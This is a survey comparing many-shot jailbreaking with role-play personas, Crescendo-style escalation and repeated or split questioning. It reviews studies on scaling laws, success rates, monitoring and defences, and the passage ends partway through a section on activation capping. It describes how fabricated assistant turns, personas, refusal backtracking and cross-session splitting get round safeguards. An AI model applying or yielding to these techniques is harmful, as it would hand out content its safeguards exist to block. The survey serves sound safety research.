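# Many-shot jailbreaking compared with role-play, gradual escalation and interrogation-style prompting

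## What is many-shot jailbreaking being compared with?

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce content that its safety training or other safeguards are meant to prevent. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic and elsewhere described many-shot jailbreaking in April 2024. The attacker fills a long prompt with dozens or hundreds of invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, and puts the real question at the end.

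An attacker can also get the same content by asking the model to play a character, leading it by small steps away from a harmless topic, or continuing to question it after it refuses. All of these methods use ordinary language and change only the text the model reads before it answers. A comparison therefore has to start with how models come to refuse and why the preceding text affects their answers so strongly.

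### How a model learns to refuse

A language model starts out as a predictor of text. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it learns the probability of each next token given the ones before it. The probability of a whole passage is then a product, which the survey *In-context Learning with Retrieved Demonstrations for Language Models* (2024) derives from the chain rule of probability:

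$$p(w_1, \dots, w_n) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} p(w_k \mid w_1, \dots, w_{k-1})$$

Pretraining, this first stage, does not teach a model to decline requests, so developers train it to do so afterwards. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) describes the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback. The developer fine-tunes the model on example answers, trains a separate reward model on comparisons between pairs of answers, and then adjusts the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation omits the separate reward model. In constitutional AI, a model produces some of the critiques and preferences, guided by principles that people wrote.

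If refusing a harmful request scores better than answering it in enough training examples, the model becomes likely to refuse, but it keeps most of the knowledge it gained in pretraining. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) therefore describes jailbreaks as attempts to close the gap between what a model can do and what it is willing to do. Many products also put filters around the model, such as a classifier that reads the user's message and can block it. These filters can fail independently of the model's training, and a jailbreak against a deployed product may have to get past both.

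### Why the earlier text has such a hold

The context window is the amount of text that a model can take as input at once. Anthropic's plain-language summary *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) gives its size as about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023, the length of a long essay, and 1,000,000 or more for some models a little over a year later. In a chat, the window holds the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's messages and the model's earlier replies. The model's parameters, or weights, do not change during use, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out, and most architectures have no long-term memory that a conversation could edit. An attacker who cannot change the weights can therefore influence the model within a single conversation only through the context.

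The context can change a model's behaviour a great deal. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3, compared prompts containing an instruction and either no examples (zero-shot), one example (one-shot), or as many as the context window would hold, typically 10 to 100 (few-shot). Each example, or shot, is a question with its answer. Performance rose with the number of shots although the weights never changed, an effect called in-context learning. For example, a model given several Chinese words with their English translations, and then one more Chinese word, will usually supply the English. Few-shot performance also improved faster with model size than zero-shot performance did.

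Researchers disagree about what goes on inside the model when this happens. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) lists several interpretations, including Bayesian inference and gradient descent. The looser description in *A Philosophical Introduction*, pattern completion, is enough here. A transcript in which an assistant has answered every question so far makes another answer more likely, while safety training makes refusal more likely. Which effect is stronger depends on the model and the transcript.

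### The four methods

Many-shot jailbreaking adds demonstrations to the prompt. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues formatted invented question-and-answer pairs as a dialogue, appended the real request and sent it all as a single query, so the target model wrote none of the replies in the dialogue. On Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023, five demonstrations had no effect, 256 worked consistently, and effectiveness grew in between according to a power law. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) notes that the effect appeared in models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Meta, and describes it as a general property of sufficiently large models with long enough context windows.

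In role-play framing, the attacker asks the model to answer as a character, or within a story, where its usual limits supposedly don't apply. Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*, steered models into personalities willing to comply with harmful instructions. In a related technique, the attacker presents the request as research or part of a game, without giving the model a new identity.

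Gradual escalation spreads an attack over several turns of real conversation with the model. The best-known version is Crescendo, which Russinovich and colleagues developed at Microsoft. It opens with a general question about the topic, and each later message refers back to something the model has just written. Each of the attacker's messages looks innocuous, so *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) concludes that a filter that scores one prompt at a time cannot detect an intent spread over many. Russinovich and colleagues attribute Crescendo's success to a model's tendency to follow patterns and to attend to recent text, especially text it generated itself.

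Interrogation-style questioning either pressures the model or splits a harmful request into parts. This is the loosest of the four groupings, and the literature has no settled name for it. *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (2024) used persuasion techniques from social science to reword plain harmful queries. Attackers also apply pressure by repeating a refused request until the model gives in. To split a request, the attacker asks for fragments that look harmless on their own, sometimes in separate conversations, and then combines the answers. Splitting a request and repeating one have little in common except that both work through questions, so a result for one may not carry over to the other.

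The table gives each method in its usual form.

| Method | Single message or several turns | Model replies in the context | Harmful content visible before the final request | Attacker adapts to replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many-shot jailbreaking | Single message | Invented | Yes, in nearly every demonstration | No |
| Role-play framing | Usually a single message | Usually none | Usually not; framing and request arrive together | Optional |
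| Gradual escalation | Several turns | Real | Little in the user's messages; increasingly in the model's replies | Yes |
| Interrogation-style questioning | Usually several turns | Real, often including refusals | Yes if the attacker repeats the request; hardly if the attacker divides it | Usually |

The entries in the table are less clear-cut than they look. *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (2026) describes a method that rewrites a whole multi-turn dialogue as one message, so the number of turns depends partly on how the prompt is formatted. Attacks also adapt to different degrees. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) analyzed five published multi-turn attacks and found that three plan their prompts before the conversation begins and adjust them only when something goes wrong, while Crescendo and one other write each prompt based on the last reply.

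People also combine these methods. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, had 48 students attack an Italian-English model and labelled the 1,364 resulting conversations by technique. Most conversations received more than one label. Role play was combined with another technique 331 times.

Taxonomies of attacks also group these methods differently. Giarrusso and colleagues put many-shot jailbreaking and gradual escalation in one family because both corrupt the conversational context instead of making an openly harmful request at the start. They class insistence as persuasion and divided requests as cognitive overload. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a systematisation of multi-turn attacks, sort attacks by how the attacker organises a harmful aim across turns and sessions, which they consider different in kind from repeating or rephrasing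 one malicious request. Under their scheme, gradual escalation is closer to a well-planned series of divided questions than to a many-shot prompt.

Some attacks use character strings that an algorithm has optimised against a model, or requests disguised in an encoding such as Base64. These are a different kind of attack because they work through unusual input rather than the content of a conversation.

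### What the attacker may do, and what counts as success

All four methods need only black-box access, in which the attacker sends text and reads the model's reply. White-box access would add the model's internals, such as its weights, gradients or hidden states. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) restricts its attacker further, forbidding changes to the system prompt or message history.

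That last condition fits two of the four methods badly. Anil and colleagues say that the standard many-shot attack requires access through a programming interface (an API), because consumer chat products do not let users insert invented dialogue histories. In Crescendo, the attacker often backtracks by editing a refused question and resubmitting it, which removes the refusal from the conversation history. Someone defending a particular product therefore needs to know whether its users can write the assistant's turns and whether they can erase parts of the conversation.

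A safety monitor may also see only part of an attack. Li and colleagues distinguish three types of monitor by how much they observe. A turn-level monitor inspects the current message and reply, a session-level monitor reads the whole conversation, and a cross-session monitor can link several conversations. In principle, a turn-level monitor can see a whole many-shot prompt, since it is all in one message. If an attacker splits a request across separate accounts or chats, even a session-level monitor can't see the whole request.

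Studies usually measure an attack by its attack success rate, which they calculate in two common ways. Zhang and colleagues report the percentage of 159 harmful test behaviours for which the attack eventually obtained the content. Other studies report the percentage of attempts that succeed. For the same attack on the same model, the two rates diverge quickly once the attacker may retry. If each attempt independently succeeds 10% of the time, 20 attempts produce at least one success about 88% of the time.

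The number of tries is part of the attack budget, which covers the turns, retries, restarts and total queries an attacker may use. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025), for example, allowed its automated Crescendo attacker ten turns and ten backtracks per trial, and ran twenty trials for each model and objective. Wei and colleagues show how a larger budget can raise the success rate. Their most successful single attack on Claude v1.3 worked on 84% of 32 curated harmful prompts, while an attacker who could try 28 different attacks on each prompt, and needed only one to work, reached 100%.

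Each study also needs a judge, the person or program that decides whether a response counts as a success. Wei and colleagues labelled outputs by hand as a refusal, an on-topic answer or unclear, and did not grade the quality of the answers. Anil and colleagues used a classifier that detects refusals. Many later studies use another language model, which creates other problems. When Russinovich and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4 to judge Crescendo's results, its output sometimes stated that the target had completed the task but did not record a success, with the explanation that doing so would violate its safety rules. They added a second round of GPT-4 evaluation to catch such cases, and checked the highest-scoring responses themselves.

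Zhang and colleagues ran the five attacks under common conditions and found that the ranking changed substantially with the budget and the judge. According to Ulurmak and Kurban, a safety test's success rate has no definite meaning unless the test states six things: the prohibited behaviours, the attacker's access, the attempt budget, the judge, the number of legitimate requests refused, and the exact version and settings of the system.

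### The first general account of why jailbreaks work

Wei and colleagues offered the first general explanation of why jailbreaks work in 2023, before the papers on many-shot jailbreaking and Crescendo appeared. They proposed that safety training fails in two ways.

The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. One attack that Wei and colleagues tested told the model to begin its answer with an agreeable opening phrase. The instruction looks harmless, so instruction-following training favours obeying it, and once the model has written the phrase, a refusal is unlikely to follow. Under this attack, GPT-4 gave on-topic answers to 22% of the curated harmful prompts, compared with 6% when a neutral greeting replaced the agreeable phrase. Wei and colleagues interpreted the popular role-play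 prompts of the time in the same way, with dense instructions for playing the character drawing on instruction following and a required opening in the character's name drawing on text prediction.

The other failure is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can have abilities that its safety training didn't cover. The example here was Base64, an encoding that turns ordinary text into strings of letters and digits. GPT-4 was more vulnerable than the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo because it was better able to follow requests in Base64. It gave on-topic answers to 34% of the harmful ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3%, apparently because it couldn't read them, and 91% of its responses were unclear.

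Wei and colleagues concluded that scale alone would not fix either failure. Competing objectives come from the training objective itself, which for GPT-4's predecessors included a penalty for drifting from the pretrained model, and a bigger model has more abilities that safety training can miss. The researchers also doubted that patching one attack at a time would work. Claude v1.3 had apparently been trained against harmful role play, and every role-play attack in their set failed on it, but other attacks succeeded on the same prompts.

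Much of the field still uses this account, though as a hypothesis. Wei and colleagues could confirm it only indirectly because the models were proprietary. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it a prominent hypothesis and says that the specific reasons safeguards fail are still not well enough understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) addresses the mismatch half of the account by testing whether attacks that a model resists individually succeed when combined.

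The account is also rather coarse for comparing the four methods. Almost any persuasive prompt sets helpfulness against safety in some sense, and almost any unusual prompt lies outside the safety training data. Neither idea by itself predicts how success should grow with the number of demonstrations, or whether a model's own replies should influence it more than invented ones.

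## How does many-shot jailbreaking work, and how does it scale?

In 2024, Anil and colleagues measured how much each added demonstration helps an attacker and found a curve regular enough to use for forecasting. Later researchers have repeated the measurement on other models and disputed some of what it seemed to show.

### The 2024 experiments

Anil and colleagues tested for three kinds of unwanted behaviour, mostly on Claude 2.0. The first test used malicious requests in four categories. A model without harmlessness training generated both the requests and the compliant answers. The second test used yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy and narcissism. In the third, they asked 568 harmless questions and counted how often the model replied with an insult.

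About eight demonstrations raised the rate of insulting responses above 50%, and 256 raised it above 90%. On the personality questions, Claude 2.0 gave the malign answer almost every time when the prompt contained more than 128 demonstrations. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 (70B) and Mistral 7B did the same on the psychopathy questions.

The malicious requests needed more demonstrations. The table shows the percentage of Claude 2.0's responses that the team's refusal classifier flagged as harmful. The classifier was about 98% accurate on 2,000 hand-labelled examples.

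| Demonstrations | Violent or hateful | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 16 | 0.0 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 32 | 3.9 | 18.4 | 8.2 | 11.7 |
| 64 | 13.7 | 36.7 | 33.2 | 31.3 |
| 128 | 28.9 | 51.2 | 64.5 | 39.8 |
| 205 | 39.1 | 72.7 | 67.6 | 57.4 |

The attack works better with 256 demonstrations than with five, but no single number marks the point at which it starts to work. Eight demonstrations were enough to elicit insults, while most of the violent and hateful requests still got no harmful answer with 205. Anil and colleagues saw no plateau even with their longest prompts, which were nearly 70,000 tokens, although the discrimination rate rose by only three points over the last step.

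A separate part of the team then repeated the attack with its own code on 200 behaviours from HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests. With 128 demonstrations, the attack succeeded against Claude 2.0 on 31% of the behaviours. The HarmBench paper's best result for that model was 2%, from an automated attack called PAIR. The 31% isn't comparable with the table above, because the requests, demonstrations and judge were different. The team thought 31% might be an underestimate, since some types of harm had few distinct requests to draw demonstrations from.

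### The power law

To describe how the attack grows, Anil and colleagues stopped counting successes and measured the probability that the model assigns to a given harmful answer. Averaged over many questions, it follows this equation:

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log P(\text{harmful answer} \mid n \text{ shots})\right] = C\,n^{-\alpha} + K$$

The left-hand side is the expected negative log-probability of the harmful answer. It is zero if the model is certain to give that answer, and it grows as the answer becomes less likely. On the right, $n$ is the number of demonstrations, and $C$ sets how resistant the model is at the start. The exponent $\alpha$ sets how fast further demonstrations reduce that resistance, and $K$ is the lower limit that the curve approaches as $n$ grows.

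If $K$ is zero, the relation is a straight line on log-log axes. The line has slope $-\alpha$ and height $\log C$ at one demonstration, which is why researchers call $C$ the intercept. If $K$ is positive, the line bends and levels off.

Log-probabilities are useful because sampling answers usually misses rare events. Suppose the chance of a harmful answer is one in a million after 4 demonstrations and one in a thousand after 32. A tester who samples 100 answers at each length will most likely see no harmful answers and may conclude that the extra demonstrations did nothing, even though the negative log-probability has halved from 13.8 to 6.9. If the same curve continues with $K = 0$, another eightfold increase, to 256 demonstrations, halves it again to about 3.5. The chance of a harmful answer is then about 3%, so the tester would probably see at least one in 100 samples.

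However, the equation tracks the probability of one particular text. The negative log-probability of a text is a sum over all its tokens, and for the malicious requests it reaches the hundreds. The model is then almost certain not to produce that exact wording, even where it often complies in other words. The curve shows the trend, but researchers still need to sample answers to find out how far it must fall before jailbreaks succeed.

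A worked example shows what the two main parameters do. The numbers are invented. Let $K = 0$, and suppose that jailbreaks start to succeed once the negative log-probability has fallen to 2. Solving $C\,n^{-\alpha} = 2$ for the number of demonstrations gives

$$n = \left(\frac{C}{2}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

| | $C = 8$ | $C = 16$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha = 0.5$ | 16 demonstrations | 64 demonstrations |
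| $\alpha = 0.25$ | 256 demonstrations | 4,096 demonstrations |

Doubling $C$ multiplies the number of demonstrations an attacker needs by $2^{1/\alpha}$, which is 4 when $\alpha$ is 0.5 and 16 when $\alpha$ is 0.25. If the 205-demonstration prompts were the ones that approached 70,000 tokens, each demonstration took about 340 tokens, and 4,096 of them would need about 1.4 million, more than many context windows can hold. That can be a real obstacle to an attacker, but it disappears when the developer extends the window far enough.

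Reducing $\alpha$ to zero would make the demonstrations ineffective, and a $K$ above 2 would keep the curve from reaching the threshold. Anil and colleagues found that safety training mostly raised $C$, while *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* reports that fine-tuning can also flatten the slope.

The equation also fails at zero demonstrations, where $n^{-\alpha}$ is infinite. Anil and colleagues therefore tried a bounded version:

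$$C\left(1 + \frac{n}{n_c}\right)^{-\alpha} + K$$

This formula is finite at $n = 0$ and behaves like the simple law once $n$ is well above the fitted constant $n_c$. It closely matched the psychopathy results of an older line of models, even for short prompts. The team conceded that the close match might be only because the formula has one more adjustable parameter.

### Topic, format, size and combination

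Many-shot jailbreaking would be far less worrying if the demonstrations had to match the request, because an attacker who wants dangerous information usually doesn't have it and so can't write demonstrations that contain it. Anil and colleagues tested whether they have to match by keeping the final request in the deception category and varying the categories of the demonstrations. Demonstrations about discrimination alone failed, but demonstrations drawn from every category except deception worked about as well as matching ones.

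The team repeated the diverse version for each of the four categories. The mismatch lowered success in most of them, but success still rose steadily with more demonstrations. They suggest that a long and diverse enough prompt could act as a universal jailbreak, though this extrapolates from four categories on one model.

Changing the labels that mark the two speakers in the dialogue shifted the intercept but left the slope about the same, and the altered versions were, if anything, more effective. Anil and colleagues suspect this is because unusual formats fall outside the data used in safety training. They also found that, over the first few exchanges, the model's internal representations of unfamiliar labels came to resemble those of the normal user and assistant labels, meaning that the model infers from context who is speaking.

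*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* reports less uniform results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. Substitute labels left the slope unchanged on the insult data but flattened it on three sets of harmful questions. The slope may therefore be independent of format only for some models and tasks.

In the Claude 2.0 family, larger models tended to need fewer demonstrations because their exponents were larger, meaning they learned faster from whatever was in the prompt, including the attack. The relationship between size and exponent isn't settled, however. For an older line of models with up to 52 billion parameters, Anil and colleagues could fit results on two harmless question sets with an equation in which size changes the floor but not the exponent. The same equation did not fit the psychopathy data.

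"Many-shot Jailbreaking" also reports that combining the technique with the agreeable-opening attack, which Wei and colleagues had used to illustrate competing objectives, raised the probability of a harmful response at every prompt length tested. In the HarmBench replication, combining the demonstrations with other attacks raised the success rate from 31% to around 40%.

In the power law, a second jailbreak helps by lowering $C$, which reduces the number of demonstrations needed. Halving $C$ cuts that number to a quarter if $\alpha$ is 0.5, and to a sixteenth if $\alpha$ is 0.25. A model that looks safe against many-shot prompts that fit within its context window may therefore not be safe when the attacker adds a second jailbreak.

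Some combinations help less. Adding a character string that an algorithm had optimised to produce compliance made a large difference when the prompt had no demonstrations, but only a small one in longer prompts. Anil and colleagues speculate that the string's effect depends on its position and weakens as more text surrounds it.

### The parallel with harmless learning

Power laws of the same form appeared in tasks unrelated to safety. Anil and colleagues gave the base model behind Claude 2.0 increasing numbers of worked examples from six ordinary question sets, on subjects such as trivia, logic and common sense. The negative log-probability of the right answer fell along the same kind of curve.

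"Many-shot Jailbreaking" treats the similar scaling curves of the attack and ordinary in-context learning as some evidence that both rely on the same mechanism. If so, a developer can't simply remove the vulnerability, because learning tasks from examples is one of the main reasons for having a long context window. The evidence is indirect, since different processes can produce curves of the same shape.

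To show how such a curve could arise, Anil and colleagues analysed a toy model that summarises each demonstration as a vector. A single attention head (a component that gathers information from earlier positions in the text) averages these vectors and passes the average to the final question. The average is noisy when there are few demonstrations, but it settles towards its long-run value as their number $n$ grows. The gap between the expected success rate and its limit then shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, which is a power law with an exponent of 1. The team left it to future work to check whether anything similar happens in a real model. Bayesian accounts offer another possible explanation.

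### Why it matters who appears to be speaking

The basic attack requires API access because the attacker has to insert invented assistant turns. These turns influence the model because of how developers train chat models. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* explains that special markers surround each speaker's text and that a chat model learns to treat the speakers differently. User turns can contain anything, including harmful requests and errors, while assistant turns usually show the model following instructions within its safety limits. An invented assistant turn therefore makes harmful answers look like the model's own earlier replies.

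An interface that lets users write only their own turns removes this advantage, but the attack may still work because users can include a dialogue as ordinary text in their turn, and the results on format suggest that models can learn unfamiliar speaker labels from the prompt.

In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much presentation matters for newer models. They showed a model eight harmful answers on one narrow subject, either as an assistant's earlier answers or as documents to consult, then asked unrelated questions and counted misaligned answers. On Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, presenting the text as an assistant's answers raised the rate of misaligned answers by 30.0 percentage points for risky financial advice and 31.6 points for advice on extreme sports. When they presented the same text as documents, the rate stayed below 1%.

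The effect depended on whether the context presented the answers as behaviour to continue, not on the question-and-answer layout. The layout had no effect when the prompt labelled the exchanges as bad examples or as somebody else's case. Gemini also followed harmful answers presented as a software tool's output, while xAI's Grok 4.1 largely resisted them. Liu and colleagues also screened other models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and several showed no gap between the two presentations.

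The final questions were mostly harmless ones that a model has no reason to refuse, so this wasn't a jailbreak test in the usual sense. That may be why eight narrow examples were enough, while narrow demonstrations failed to elicit deceptive content from Claude 2.0. A few examples can give a model a bad attitude without stopping it from refusing harmful requests. The experiment always used eight examples, so it provides no evidence about the power law.

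### Longer contexts

In early 2025, *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* reproduced the power-law pattern on Llama 3.1 8B with up to 48 demonstrations. The unmodified model was highly susceptible to attacks with 48 demonstrations, while attacks with zero or four generally failed.

In tests with much longer prompts, success did not rise steadily with length. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, used prompts of up to 128,000 tokens on Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. When the prompt began with a malicious instruction, success typically peaked at 512 to 1,024 tokens, dropped, and rose again near the maximum length. The team also filled prompts of the same lengths with 128, 512 or 2,048 demonstrations. The results followed the length of the prompt more closely than the number of demonstrations.

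The content of the demonstrations mattered little. Covering diverse topics was not consistently better than covering one, contrary to the 2024 result. Kim and colleagues suggest the difference may arise because they used public datasets, while the earlier team generated new material. On the Llama models, harmless questions and answers worked at least as well as harmful ones, and even meaningless filler text was effective.

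If harmless text works as well as harmful demonstrations, the model can't simply be copying an example of harmful compliance. Kim and colleagues found that before instruction tuning, Llama 3.1 8B became more vulnerable after harmful demonstrations and stayed robust after harmless ones, as in-context learning predicts. The tuned version resisted harmful demonstrations better than the untuned one but was more vulnerable after harmless ones. Length itself seems to weaken safety training, separately from anything the model learns from the demonstrations. *LongSafety* (2025), a benchmark of safety in long contexts, suggests that long text on a sensitive subject may also activate harmful knowledge in the model, even if the text doesn't contain that knowledge.

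These results don't disprove the power law, because Kim and colleagues counted successes on 50 requests and did not fit log-probabilities. Most of their experiments also began with a malicious instruction, so they tested long contexts combined with another jailbreak. With a safe instruction, the models mostly resisted until the prompt approached its maximum length. Still, the findings are a good reason to include harmless text of equal length as a control in any many-shot test, because without it a tester can't separate the effect of the demonstrations from the effect of the length.

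### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers can adjust how much of this they do. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether more reasoning helps OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini resist attacks. Neither model had been trained against the many-shot attack.

The first experiments used arithmetic, where success is easy to judge. The attacker controlled a passage that the model was told to ignore, and filled it with examples of the wrong answers the model was supposed to imitate. Longer attacks succeeded more often, but for an attack of any fixed length, the success rate approached zero as the model did more reasoning.

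The one exception was an attack meant to make the model give the correct answer multiplied by seven. It failed at very low levels of reasoning, apparently because the model couldn't do the extra multiplication. As reasoning increased, the attack succeeded more often at first, then less often.

The results for harmful requests were less clear. Many-shot attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time on a standard set of misuse requests, but up to 25% of the time after the researchers reworded them. More reasoning didn't clearly help with the reworded requests. Zaremba and colleagues say this is because it was often unclear whether an answer to a reworded request broke the rules. That is plausible, since people also disagree about such cases. The best evidence that reasoning protects against many-shot attacks therefore comes from arithmetic.

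An attacker can also try to make the model reason less. Zaremba and colleagues tested a version of this attack with 64 demonstrations and found o1-preview much more robust to it than o1-mini. They point out that a monitor could flag an unusually small amount of reasoning.

It is unclear how far the benefit extends to other models. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), which covers a range of attacks and models, proposes that extra reasoning helps more when an attack resembles what the model saw in training, and adds most to models that are already robust. If that's right, the o1 results may overstate the benefit for models with weaker safety training. The heat maps from OpenAI's experiments also don't show whether reasoning raises $C$, flattens the slope or adds a floor, and these effects would have very different consequences for a model with a million-token context window.

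Studies specifically on many-shot attacks have been slow to test newer models and longer prompts. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) evaluates a defence on models that include Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, all from early 2025 or before. Average prompt lengths ranged from 1,647 to 5,330 tokens, although five of the eight models listed accept at least 128,000 tokens.

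## Does role-play framing work in the same way?

Unlike a many-shot prompt, a role-play prompt usually contains no examples. It tells the model who it is, what kind of text it is writing, or who is asking. People call all three role play, but each gives the model a different reason to answer.

### Identity, fiction and authority

Giving a model a new identity changes whose words it predicts. In pretraining, a model learns to continue text in the voices of many kinds of people. On one account, the persona selection model, later training selects and refines one of these characters, the helpful Assistant, but the others remain available. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) points out that a persona can be nearly absent by default and still appear when a system prompt asks for it. The Assistant's character includes refusing harmful requests, but a ruthless character would be unlikely to refuse them.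 *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites some evidence for this account from inside a model, where researchers found a feature that activates on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening or weakening this feature made misaligned behaviour more or less common.

A fictional framing can change the task while leaving the model as the Assistant. An assistant should refuse to help plan a robbery, but there is nothing wrong with writing a robbery scene, so the model has to work out whether the details in the scene would be useful in a real robbery. Anyone judging whether a jailbreak succeeded has the same problem. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel et al., 2026) scores what a reader could extract from a response, even if it is embedded in a story. It gives separate ratings for legitimisation (whether the response treats the harmful behaviour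 as acceptable) and enablement (whether it gives usable help). For example, a villain's speech can score high on legitimisation but zero on enablement.

A claim of authority changes who seems to be asking. A question about poisons is more likely to have a good purpose if it comes from a toxicologist, but the model can't check who is asking. However, *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that four small open-weight models refused harmless prompts more often when an unverifiable claim of authority came first. The effect was much weaker in German than in French. Because the prompts were harmless, the experiment doesn't show whether claiming a profession helps to obtain content that the model should refuse.

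### From "Do Anything Now" to automated personas

Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, users began sharing prompts that told it to act as a character without restrictions. The best-known family was called "Do Anything Now", or DAN. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) gathered 15,140 prompts posted on Reddit, Discord and other sites over the following year, and identified 1,405 as jailbreaks. The jailbreaks averaged 555 tokens, about one and a half times the length of ordinary prompts. Five of them succeeded 95% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of the five had been online for more than 240 days.

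Many prompts in the collection combined several techniques, so the results don't isolate the effect of role play. Some of the test questions were also mild. Across six models, political lobbying had the highest success rate of any category, at 85.5%, followed by legal opinions.

OpenAI responded to these prompts, and about 71% of them succeeded less than 10% of the time on the version of ChatGPT released in November 2023. But when Shen and colleagues changed a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts, those prompts' success rate rose from 47.7% to 85.7%. The new safeguard seems to have depended heavily on the prompts' exact wording.

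Writing a good persona by hand took hours, so Shah and colleagues automated it in 2023. For each of 43 prohibited categories, GPT-4 produced one question, five personas likely to answer it, and three prompts per persona. The team sampled three answers to each prompt, or 1,935 per target model. With these prompts, the share of harmful answers rose from 0.23% to 42.48% on GPT-4, from 0.23% to 35.92% on Vicuna-33B (an open model), and from 1.40% to 61.03% on Claude 2. These figures are probably too low, because the classifier used to identify harmful answers missed about a third of them in a hand-labelled sample.

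It is less clear what the percentages measure. One of the published questions asks for a description of the roles of men and women in society. A model can answer that harmlessly, and the prejudice came from the persona, so the low baseline doesn't show that the models were refusing. Promoting xenophobia (96.3%), disinformation (83.0%) and sexism (80.7%) were among the most successful categories, and in all three the harm lies largely in the attitude the answer expresses. When a person adjusted the prompts, the team also obtained practical instructions for making drugs and explosives. Personas can therefore get models to give instructions they would otherwise refuse, but the headline figures don't show how often this happens.

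### Taking a role-play prompt apart

In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) used plainly harmful requests from two benchmarks, which models would be expected to refuse without role play. They wrote four role-play settings: academic threat analysis, military intelligence, a security exercise and historical case analysis. Across four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, refusal rates fell from 41.0–99.4% without role play to 0–10.4% with it. For three of the models, the role-play prompts also lacked the default system message, which may account for some of the drop.

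In a second experiment, the team kept the system message fixed and divided each prompt into a persona, a scenario and task instructions. The table shows how much harmful compliance rose, on average, when they added one part to the others.

| Part added | Parts already present | Rise in harmful compliance (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Task instructions | 38.4 |
| Task instructions | Scenario | 53.7 |
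| Persona | Scenario and task instructions | 12.4 |

The persona added the least, although compliance was already higher by then and had less room to rise. All four settings were professional, so the result may not apply to outlaw characters or fiction. Still, it suggests that the character doesn't explain every role-play jailbreak, since a situation and a set of instructions can produce most of the increase in compliance.

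Chowdhury and colleagues also looked at what happened inside the models. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and took the difference between the model's average internal states for the two. Call this difference $r$ without role play and $\delta$ with it. The score

$$\rho = \frac{\langle \delta, r \rangle}{\lVert r \rVert^2}$$

is 1 if role play leaves the difference as strong as before along its original direction, and 0 if nothing remains along that direction. Where role play had overcome a refusal, the score in the later layers was 0.75 to 0.80 at the words of the request, but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the tokens just before the answer. Where the model still refused, the second figure was 0.26 to 0.30.

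So under role play, the model's internal states still distinguished the harmful request from harmless ones as it read the request, but that distinction had mostly faded by the time it began to answer. Editing the states just before the answer brought refusals back, which shows that those states affect the outcome. But the edits were crude, and one that reversed the scenario's effect also raised refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B and 87.4 points in Gemma 2 9B.

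### Distance from the Assistant

If a persona replaces the Assistant, the change should be visible inside the model. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this change with a method similar to earlier work on persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answer questions as 275 characters and averaged the internal activity for each character. The averages varied most along a direction running from fantastical characters, such as ghosts and bards, to evaluators and consultants, and the default Assistant was close to the evaluators and consultants. The paper defines the Assistant Axis as the default Assistant's average activity minus the average across the role-playing characters.

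The team then used 1,100 combinations of persona and question from Shah and colleagues' dataset. The rate of harmful answers rose from 0.5–4.5% without a persona to 65.3–88.5% with one, though the earlier caution about that dataset's questions applies here. Pushing the models' activity towards the Assistant end reduced harmful answers considerably, while refusals rose only slightly and only in some models. The models mostly still engaged with the question and gave a harmless answer.

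A constant push can damage ordinary performance, so Lu and colleagues also tested a method that intervenes only when needed, which they call activation capping:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau, 0)$$

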